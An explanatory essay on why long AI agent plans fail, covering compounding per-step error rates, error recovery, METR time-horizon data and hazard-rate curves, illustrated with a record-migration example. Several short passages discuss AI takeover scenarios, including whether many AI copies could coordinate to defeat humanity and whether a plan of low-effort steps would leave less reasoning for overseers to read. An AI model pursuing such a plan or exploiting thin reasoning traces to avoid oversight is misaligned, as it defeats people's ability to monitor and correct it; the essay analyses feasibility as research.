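# Reliability of long multi-step plans built mostly from low-effort actions

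## What does it mean for a plan to be built mostly from low-effort actions?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, where it acts, sees the result, and acts again. Companies use agents to write software, research questions on the web and handle customer requests, and a single job can take hundreds or thousands of actions. Most of these actions are easy. Opening a page or copying a value into a form needs little thought, so a model can do it quickly and with little compute. A few actions are hard and benefit from careful reasoning. The whole plan is reliable only if the agent gets the hard choices right and also gets through all the easy actions without a mistake that ruins the result.

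Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer, order and invoice records from one software provider to another. The job takes 1,000 steps. Of these, 980 are routine, such as exporting a batch of records, renaming a column, uploading a file, comparing record counts in the two systems, or telling a department that its data has moved. The other 20 are hard decisions. The old system may hold two addresses for one customer, and the agent must decide which to keep. "Closed" may mean "paid" in the old system and "cancelled" in the new one. The agent must also choose which day staff stop using the old system and which day to delete it. An easy step can still be important. The command that deletes the old system is one line long, and an agent that has already decided to delete the system can issue it without further thought.

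### Steps, runs and reasoning effort

Each action the agent takes, whether a tool call, a message or an edit, counts as one step, and a run is one complete attempt at the job. *ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making agents cheaper, describes what happens within a step. The environment, which may be a database or a web page, returns an observation. The model receives this along with the goal and the history of what it has seen and done. It then generates text for its own use to work out what to do, followed by the action. The action changes something, the environment returns a new observation, and the loop starts again.

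Reasoning effort is the amount of text a model generates for itself before it acts. Many current models let the user set it to low, medium or high. A low-effort action is a step the agent takes after generating little or no such text. For a web agent, Yang and colleagues give opening a known address as an example of a step that needs only low effort, and navigating a complicated site as an example of one that needs more.

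Effort costs money and time because of the way these models produce text. They generate it one token after another, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token occupies the chips for a moment and delays whatever comes next, and providers generally charge by the token. Yang and colleagues therefore count the cost of a step as all the tokens that the agent generates in it, reasoning and action together. If $e_t$ is the effort at step $t$, and $c(e_t)$ the number of tokens that the step then takes, a run of $T$ steps costs

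$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(e_t).$$

The agent reasons again at every step, so a setting that adds little delay to a single question can add hours over a thousand steps. A commenter on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the output of large models at about 100 tokens a second. At that rate, an action of 50 tokens takes half a second, and the same action after 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes most of a minute. Over 1,000 steps, excluding the time tools take, the total rises from about eight minutes to about fourteen hours. The commenter was arguing that models are fast even so, since a person who works eight hours a day at one token a second is 300 times slower.

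An agent can change its effort level during a run. Yang and colleagues train a small second model that picks an effort level before each step. Changing the effort level has a practical advantage over handing the easy steps to a smaller, cheaper model. A model can store intermediate results for text it has processed and reuse them at any effort level, whereas a different model would have to process the whole history again. Mixing a few slow steps with many fast ones is therefore technically simple, though not necessarily safe.

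### Planning, execution and kinds of error

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, carrying them out. Its example is an agent that books a flight. The plan may be to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. To execute the plan, the agent fetches one piece of information after another and combines each with what it has already established. An agent can have a perfect plan and still add up a fare wrongly. Sinha and colleagues think that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning or planning, perhaps because execution looks mundane. People who have learnt a task are usually reliable at it, and they get better with practice.

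In a real run, the agent alternates between planning and acting. If the new provider rejects a file format at step 400, the agent has to plan again before it can continue. The 20 hard decisions in the migration do not all come at the start, and the agent cannot foresee all of them.

Errors divide in a similar way. A slip is a wrong execution of a step that the agent knows how to do correctly or has correct instructions for. For example, an agent told to write dates day first does so for 300 batches of records, then puts the month first in batch 301. A wrong decision is a correctly executed step that follows from a bad choice or a false belief. For example, an agent wrongly concludes that the company no longer needs customers who have ordered nothing for five years, and correctly exports everyone else. Comparing each step with the plan will expose the swapped dates but not the missing customers,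 because the plan itself excludes them. A slip can also cause a wrong decision, as when an agent misreads a number at step 12 and then acts sensibly on the misread number at step 13.

An agent can recover from either kind of error by noticing it and removing its effects before it ruins the plan. An error is fatal if the agent does not recover from it and the plan fails as a result. Whether a slip is fatal can depend on when the agent notices it. The agent can compare the two sets of dates, find batch 301 and load it again only while the old system still exists, because after that nobody can tell whether 03/04 fell in March or in April. Other errors, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, leave no time for recovery. If a plan depends on secrecy, an otherwise harmless slip can be fatal because somebody sees it.

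Simple calculations about long plans often leave out recovery from errors. In one part of their analysis, Sinha and colleagues assume that a model never corrects itself, so any single error makes the task fail. They make this assumption for illustration and say that real models may correct their mistakes.

### Why the number of hard steps matters

Computing power is limited, so an agent cannot always reason at length before every step. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models who reached a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes, and treats such limits as a possible sign of a wider shortage of chips, power and data centres.

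A given stock of chips can generate only so many tokens a day, so the more tokens each agent uses, the fewer agents can work at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the tokens that AI systems process in a day by the tokens that a human worker processes while reading, thinking and writing, to get about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do.

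In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if developers reach a new level of ability by letting each copy of a model use a hundred times as much inference (the computing used to run a trained model), instead of by training a larger model. On the day the model is ready, they can put it to work on only 1% as many tasks. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* lists the same effect. But Ord's hundredfold increase applies to everything the model does. A plan that needed the extra reasoning on only 20 of 1,000 otherwise equal steps would take about three times as much computing power as it would without any, so the same chips could run about a third as many copies, rather than Ord's hundredth.

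The cost of running the AI determines how many migrations the company moving its records can afford to run at once and how long each one lasts. It also matters for dangerous plans, such as a well-known scenario by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which many AI systems no cleverer than people defeat humanity through speed and coordination. Karnofsky assumed that the computing power used to create the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Ryan Kidd, in *Scaling inference* (2025), found the scenario much less plausible if the first such systems were as expensive to run as OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting, which at the time cost about $3,000 for a single task in the ARC-AGI puzzle test.

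A rough calculation by Ryan Greenblatt in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* points to the same conclusion. He supposed that a developer has $15 million worth of computing power an hour, that a top human expert costs $300 an hour, and that an AI system of equal ability costs ten times as much but works four hours for each of the expert's. That gives 20,000 expert equivalents, compared with earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions. Greenblatt did not expect the scarcity to last and thought it might plausibly end within three months. Kidd likewise noted that the cost of inference was falling about tenfold a year. Both used an average cost per task or per hour of work, and did not consider how much of that cost an AI system could avoid by thinking hard only occasionally during a long plan.

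A dangerous plan made up mostly of low-effort actions could also be harder to oversee, because it would leave much less of the AI system's thinking to read. Kidd expected AI systems to be easier to supervise if more of their thinking took the form of readable text, though he added that this text is not always a faithful account.

### Two opposed answers

One answer is that a few decisions settle the outcome and the other steps need little effort. Ord comes close to this when he points out that users can match the amount of inference to the task, using a thousand times the usual amount for a deep mathematical problem and no more than usual for something intuitive. By his rule of thumb, the tasks that gain most from extra inference are those that people do methodically or that take them a long time, which would not include renaming a column. He also warns that someone could use an enormous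 amount of inference on a small number of important tasks and so operate at the level of a much stronger model. In a comment on Kidd's post, the essayist Gwern gives a different reason to expect low-effort steps to suffice. Developers use extensive reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which then gives good answers with little or no search, so on this view a step that is hard now becomes routine for later models. His precedent is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which after such training played at a very high level even when it hardly looked ahead.

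Ord and Gwern were writing about separate tasks, however. A wrong answer to one mathematical problem does not affect the next, but the steps in a plan depend on each other. Yang and colleagues, who want agents to reserve high effort for the difficult steps, acknowledge that a small lapse in reasoning early in a run can affect later steps. In their tests, an agent did markedly worse when it used low effort throughout.

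The other answer is based on that dependence and on the number of low-effort steps. With so many, a ruinous slip will happen sooner or later unless the agent takes care with all of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has compared the growth of a small error rate over a long plan to compound interest. Computer Weekly quotes him on a plan of 5,000 steps and ITPro on one of 50 to 100, and the comparison does not show which length should cause concern. He was also talking about errors in models that predict how the world will respond, so those errors are closer to false beliefs than to slips. Sinha and colleagues address slips directly, hypothesising that models with perfect plans and perfect knowledge would still make mistakes in execution over a long task.

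Sceptics about an AI takeover also argue that such a plan would involve many unpredictable people, and that no system could have practised a secret worldwide conspiracy beforehand. The usual reply is that a patient agent would know its own weaknesses and avoid the steps it expected to get wrong. This reply works better for hard steps than for easy ones, because an agent can put off a negotiation it is likely to lose but has no particular reason to be wary of a routine task, such as processing its 301st batch of dates.

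Someone who holds the first answer can accept that the agent will occasionally make mistakes in the 980 routine steps, as long as it finds the damage while the old system is still available for comparison. Someone who holds the second may still doubt that the agent will go back and check batch 301 before it deletes the originals, even while agreeing that the 20 decisions matter most.

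## How quickly do small error rates add up?

How far a company can trust the 980 routine steps depends first on simple arithmetic. Suppose that the agent carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, that the outcome of one step has no influence on the next, and that a single error ruins the plan. The chance of getting two steps right is then $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all $n$ steps right is

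$$P(\text{success}) = p^n = (1-e)^n,$$

where $e = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent that averages one mistake per thousand steps would complete the 1,000-step migration only a little more than one time in three. When $e$ is small, success depends almost entirely on $ne$, the expected number of errors in a run, because $(1-e)^n \approx \exp(-ne)$. This is why similar values recur along the diagonals of the table. About 37% of runs have no errors when one is expected, but only about one run in 22,000 has none when ten are expected.

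### From error rates to plan length

Setting $p^n$ equal to a required chance of success $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest plan that the agent can complete with that chance. Sinha and colleagues derive it in this form:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with a per-step error rate of 0.1% has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 693 steps, a 90% chance of completing a 105-step plan, and a 99% chance of completing a 10-step plan. A company that wants a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-step migration needs an agent that makes about one error in 100,000 steps.

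For small error rates the formula is close to $\ln(1/s)/e$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the plan that an agent can complete at a given success rate. A small gain in accuracy therefore adds many more steps when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% lengthens the plan that an agent completes half the time from about three steps to between six and seven. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% lengthens that plan from 69 steps to 693.

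Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To have an even chance of completing 1,024 steps instead of 512, a model has to improve its step accuracy only from 99.86% to 99.93%. In a test of 1,000 separate steps, that improvement would reduce the average number of errors from 1.4 to 0.7, a difference that chance can easily hide. A loss of accuracy is just as hard to see. If turning down an agent's reasoning effort doubled its error rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, a short test might well miss the change, but the agent's plans would have to be half as long to keep the same chance of success.

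### The effect of recovery

If the agent catches a share $c$ of its errors and repairs them before they do harm, its effective error rate falls to $e(1-c)$, and

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1 - e(1-c)\right]^n.$$

If an agent makes errors on 0.1% of steps, catching 90% of those errors raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%, the same gain as making the agent ten times more accurate. Catching errors may also be much easier. For example, comparing record counts after each upload takes one more routine step, but there may be no known way to make the uploads themselves ten times more accurate.

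The share $c$ includes only errors that the agent notices, can still undo, and does undo without making new ones. If one error in five cannot be undone, like an email sent to the wrong person, $c$ cannot exceed 80%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is at most 82%, even with perfect checking. An agent may also miss errors when it rereads its own work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, cites earlier evidence that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning unless the model has something external to check against.

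The formula gives the agent one chance to catch each error. Some errors, such as the swapped dates in batch 301, stay repairable for much longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes a model for this case, in which a run moves between two states, on track and off track. If a run that is on track leaves it with probability $e$ at each step, and a run that is off track returns with probability $r$, the chance of being on track settles at

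$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

With $e$ at 0.1% and $r$ at 10%, that is 99%, whether the run has lasted 1,000 steps or 100,000. So the length of the plan hardly matters if errors can always be repaired. In the migration, they can be repaired only until the company deletes the old system.

### The effect of errors that cluster

So far every run has had the same error rate, but in practice some runs may have a much higher rate than others, for example because the agent misread the instructions at the start. Suppose that nine runs in ten have an error rate of 0.01% and the tenth has a rate of 0.91%. The average is still 0.1%, or one error per 1,000 steps, but most of the errors now occur in a tenth of the runs. About 81% of runs get through 1,000 steps without an error, compared with 37% when every run has the average rate.

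The same thing happens with any such mixture, because $(1-e)^n$ falls steeply at first and then flattens as $e$ rises. Extra errors make little difference to bad runs that would have failed anyway, but having fewer errors makes the good runs much more likely to succeed. The reverse would happen if every run had exactly one error, at a random step. The average rate would still be 0.1%, but no run would succeed.

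Clustering helps much less if the plan has to be nearly certain to work. In the mixture above, the longest plan that succeeds half the time grows from 693 steps to about 5,900. The longest plan that succeeds 99% of the time stays at 10 steps, because one run in ten is still bad and nobody knows beforehand which. Clustering therefore helps someone who can discard failed runs and start again much more than someone whose only attempt must not fail.

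### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the formula is an argument that today's language models are unfit for long outputs of any kind. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in March 2023 at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* His slides for a talk at MIT that July, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), also contain the argument. The models are autoregressive, meaning each token they produce becomes input for the next. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. LeCun concluded that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign". He used the same slide in a Harvard lecture in March 2024, and was still calling these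 models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun counts errors per token rather than per step, which makes his argument much stricter. A plan of 1,000 actions at 50 tokens each takes 50,000 tokens. To complete it half the time, a model could average no more than one ruinous error in about 72,000 tokens.

The slide does not mention its assumptions. Miranda lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

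Independence matters less than it seems to, however. For any plan, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n),$$

where $h_t$ is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at step $t$ given no failure so far. This holds however strongly the steps influence each other. LeCun's conclusion follows if the hazard rate stays above some fixed level, and it can fail only if the rate keeps falling towards zero. In the mixture of good and bad runs, the hazard rate drops as the bad runs fail, but it never drops below the 0.01% of the good ones. Clustering therefore postpones the exponential decline and does not prevent it.

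In an early comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a commenter (Gwern, according to a later paper) disputes the assumption that models cannot recover from errors. A model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

The post also quotes a defender of LeCun, Razied, who thought that mistakes would lead to more mistakes. In his example, a model writing a chess commentary states that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books do not contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no example of how to continue from it and goes on as though the queen were gone. Razied accepted that a model could stay coherent if its training data included many of its own mistakes with corrections, but he doubted that anyone could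 assemble enough of them. Training by trial and error has since become routine, and it gives models practice on their own mistakes. Razied's comment establishes that recovery is possible, but it does not give a value for $c$, which the arithmetic depends on.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a constant rate. They argue that only a small share of tokens, perhaps 5 to 10%, depends on distant context and carries most of the risk. With $k$ such key tokens among $n$, they write

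$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

They assume that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, perhaps levelling off at a maximum, and that the error rate of the other tokens approaches zero as context accumulates. Under those conditions, reliability can stop falling as length increases. They say they assembled the model from other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one test.

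Much depends on whether the lower error rate really approaches zero. Suppose the formula applies to the steps of the migration, with an error rate of 1% for the 20 hard decisions and 0.01% for the 980 routine steps. The agent gets through the decisions 82% of the time and through the routine steps 91% of the time, so the decisions are more likely to cause a failure. With the same 20 decisions and ten times as many routine steps, it gets through the routine steps only 38% of the time, so even at this very low error rate, routine steps become the main cause of failure in a long enough plan.

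*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors are independent. It gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet or adding two long numbers. The models had no calculator or other tool, and an answer counted only if all of it was correct. The study usually set 100 problems at each length and compared the results with the curve that independent errors at a constant rate would produce.

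That curve failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. But the models did worse on long tasks than it predicts, where LeCun's critics would have expected them to do better. Accuracy was almost perfect on short tasks and then collapsed around a certain length, which ranged from 7 operations to 344. Hou and colleagues describe the decline by letting the error rate itself grow with the length $N$ of the task:

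$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ is the factor by which it grows with each added operation. The fitted values of $\alpha$ range from 1.003 to 1.10. With an initial error rate of 0.1% and a growth factor of 1.02, for example, the chance of a perfect answer is 88% for 50 operations, 49% for 100 and nearly zero for 200. If the error rate stayed at 0.1%, the chances would be 95%, 90% and 82%.

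Three other curves fitted about as well, so the results show that accuracy falls faster than exponentially but don't establish the exact formula. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors at one position disturb the others, but they leave the cause open. An older paper, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), similarly found that accumulated error grew with the square of the text's length. It attributes the build-up to models learning from human text but then having to continue their own. Neither experiment has much bearing on recovery, because the models worked without tools or any response from an environment. An agent that gets an error message after uploading a file has a chance to recover that these models lacked.

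Whether errors build up may also depend on the task. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves for an idealised model that accumulated error has an upper limit when each part of an output depends only on nearby parts, as in much computer code, but a lower limit when every part depends on many distant ones. Occasional checks reduce the error, although the proof assumes that the checker is never wrong. By this reasoning, a migration in separate batches should be safer than a plan of the same length in which every message must agree with all earlier ones.

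Majumdar also shows that some errors do not depend on the plan's length. If the agent's information does not determine the right answer, no amount of skill or effort can make the agent reliable. For example, an agent that cannot find out whether "closed" meant "paid" needs someone to tell it.

There is no accepted formula to replace $p^n$. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, say it is an open question whether any general theory predicts the reliability of long tasks.

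### Kremer's O-ring model

Economists have used the same multiplication to study production. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes $n$ tasks, and the worker on task $i$ preserves on average a share $q_i$ of the product's value. The expected value of the product is therefore proportional to

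$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n.$$

A $q$ of 0.95 can mean either a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value, so the model also covers partial damage, which $p^n$ leaves out. One careless worker lowers the value of everyone else's work, and an employer cannot substitute two careless workers for one good one.

A better worker is therefore worth more among good colleagues, which is why Kremer expected firms to group skilled people together. Similarly, improving some steps of a plan helps more when the other steps are reliable. Suppose more careful reasoning cuts the error rate on the migration's 20 hard decisions from 1% to 0.1%. If the agent makes errors in 0.1% of its routine steps, the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 31% to 37%. If it makes errors in only 0.01% of them, the same improvement raises that chance from 74% to 89%, a gain more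 than twice as large.

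## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

Researchers estimate real agents' error rates from how often runs succeed, mostly by comparing tasks of different lengths. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. In practice, success falls more slowly than this as tasks get longer, but this may be because of the tasks rather than the agents.

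### METR's time horizons

Most of these comparisons use data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

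An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. To these results METR (2026) fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve, as $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, and does not measure it separately.

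A time horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in May 2025. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should struggle with a sixteen-hour one, if the longer task is just one eight-hour task after another. He suggested that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance,

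$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}},$$

and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a one in four chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is $p^n$ again, with human minutes in place of steps. Ord thought the data pointed to the same cause, a long task being a series of subtasks in which any failure is final.

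If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one-seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered that close enough to 32%, given the noise, and found that his constant-rate curve fitted about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter.

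People fit a constant failure rate less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they would have completed only about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but he pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same result.

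### A failure rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested the constant rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. One way to write it is

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

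Ord withdrew his proposal on 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because adding a parameter to a curve always improves the fit. He puts the typical value of $k$ for AI agents at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range.

The table shows the chance of success for three values of $k$, with task length given as a multiple of the 50% horizon.

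| | 1/100 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 1 (constant rate) | 99.3% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| $k$ = 0.6 (AI agents, Ord) | 95.7% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 2.6% |
| $k$ = 0.37 (people) | 88% | 66% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

At four times its 50% horizon, an agent with $k$ = 0.6 succeeds about three times as often as one with a constant failure rate. With $k$ = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, it would succeed 9% of the time, so the size of the correction to Ord's first proposal depends heavily on which estimate is right. A low $k$ is a disadvantage on short tasks. An agent with $k$ = 0.6 fails about 4% of tasks a hundredth as long as its horizon, six times the share that a constant rate predicts.

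With $k$ = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles, and it keeps falling towards zero. LeCun's exponential decline therefore does not follow, although the success rate still approaches zero as tasks get longer.

Newer models do not have a lower $k$ than older ones. They fail less often at every length, but their failure rate falls no faster. Hamilton took the gap between agents and people as a sign that people recover better from errors, but his data cannot confirm this because they record only whether each attempt passed or failed.

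### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, is an example of how misleading the 50% horizon can be. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 289 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, rounds to 4 hours and 50 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, and $k$ = 0.6 would put it at 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. Matching both of METR's horizons requires a $k$ of about 0.48, roughly halfway between Ord's value for agents and the value for people.

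Before the data for Opus 4.5 came out, Ord had expected such a human-like $k$. But when Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to all the model's results, $k$ was similar to that of other agents, which puzzled Ord. Part of the explanation may be how METR calculated the 27-minute figure. In March 2026, METR found that a mistake in its fitting procedure had made its curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. The curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every run of the later Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

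METR's tasks have also become too short for the best agents. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. By March it put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and, with the mistake corrected, a little over an hour for 80%. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of almost four hours. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to just over seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of them. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

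METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

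The data hardly constrain the 99% horizon, which matters to, for example, a company that must not lose its customer records. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that each fit better for seven models, and METR found that both predicted held-back results with similar errors. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge outside that range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but says the data do not favour either.

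METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. At the highest levels of reliability, there may be no horizon at all. Because agents sometimes fail at trivial tasks, METR also tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, a limit loosely based on research into how often people fail at them. On that curve, no task is short enough for an agent to complete it 99.9% of the time. METR assumed this limit rather than measuring it, but if it held for each routine step of the migration and every failure were fatal, the agent would get through 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

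### Two studies that report a rising rate

METR records how a run ended but does not use when it went wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) looks at individual steps. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models, none near the 2026 frontier, on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances up to date or making a series of edits to a short string. In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next one. No link was hard, but the model could not plan the route in advance. Seven of the nine models completed every chain of two links. With sixteen links, the best model completed a third of the chains and four models completed none.

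A constant error rate fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal nevertheless concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. That conclusion does not follow if the average includes steps taken after the first error, as it appears to, because Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from errors. If an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers, its average accuracy over a 30-step run will fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten.

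A fairer test is to compare success on chains of different lengths. DeepSeek-V3 completed all the four-link chains, 67% of the eight-link chains and 27% of the sixteen-link chains. Its failure rate per link was nearly constant, at about 10% between four and eight links and 11% between eight and sixteen. For Qwen2.5-72B, the same calculation gives a rise from 3% to 21%. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model had only 15 attempts at each length, too few to show whether the failure rate is constant or rises with length.

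Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also report in *Beyond pass@1* that reliability falls faster than a constant rate would predict. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times in an ordinary agent loop and three times with a scratchpad for notes. In the ordinary loop, average success was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on those taking 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on those taking 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on those taking more than two hours. The scratchpad didn't help any of the models on the longer tasks.

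Khanal and colleagues base their argument mainly on two comparisons. They treat the medium tasks as twice as long as the short ones, and the long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so at a constant failure rate it would have completed $0.758^4$, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo completed 12% of the medium tasks, when at a constant rate it would have completed 29%.

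The paper's figures for the other models do not support a general rule. With the same factor of four, eight of the ten models did better on the long tasks than a constant rate predicts. A factor of four is also too small if length is measured in human time, because the shortest long task takes a person six times as long as the longest short one. With a factor of six, all ten models beat the prediction, including Qwen3 30B, which scored 22% against a predicted 19%. So in human time, these results agree with Hamilton's.

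Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline to positively correlated errors, since an agent that makes a wrong tool call or forms a wrong belief tends to persist in it. But correlation alone makes a flawless run more likely, as the mixture of good and bad runs showed. For success to fall faster than $p^n$, agents that can still succeed must become more likely to err, or errors must become harder to repair. Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after reading its own earlier ones, could have that effect if the early errors don't themselves cause the task to fail.

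Khanal and colleagues' evidence from early failures does not show errors building up. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. Those runs failed too early for many errors to have accumulated. Either the very long tasks were harder from the start, or their first subtasks were longer, because the researchers divided every task into three to six subtasks, whatever its length. Some long runs may also have failed because they reached the study's limits on steps and input text.

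The study also looked for "meltdowns", moments when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. It flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on very long tasks, typically around step 17, though the model was among the best on those tasks. The test measures the variety of tools in the last five calls, and in effect flags a run when those calls use four or more different tools. It could therefore flag an agent that is working normally, and it would miss one stuck repeating a single call.

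### Why tasks of mixed difficulty matter

Better evidence might still show that the hazard rate rises within runs. That would not contradict Hamilton, because his curve compares success on one-hour tasks with success on longer ones, rather than tracking a single run over time. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the average hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, even when it is constant within every task.

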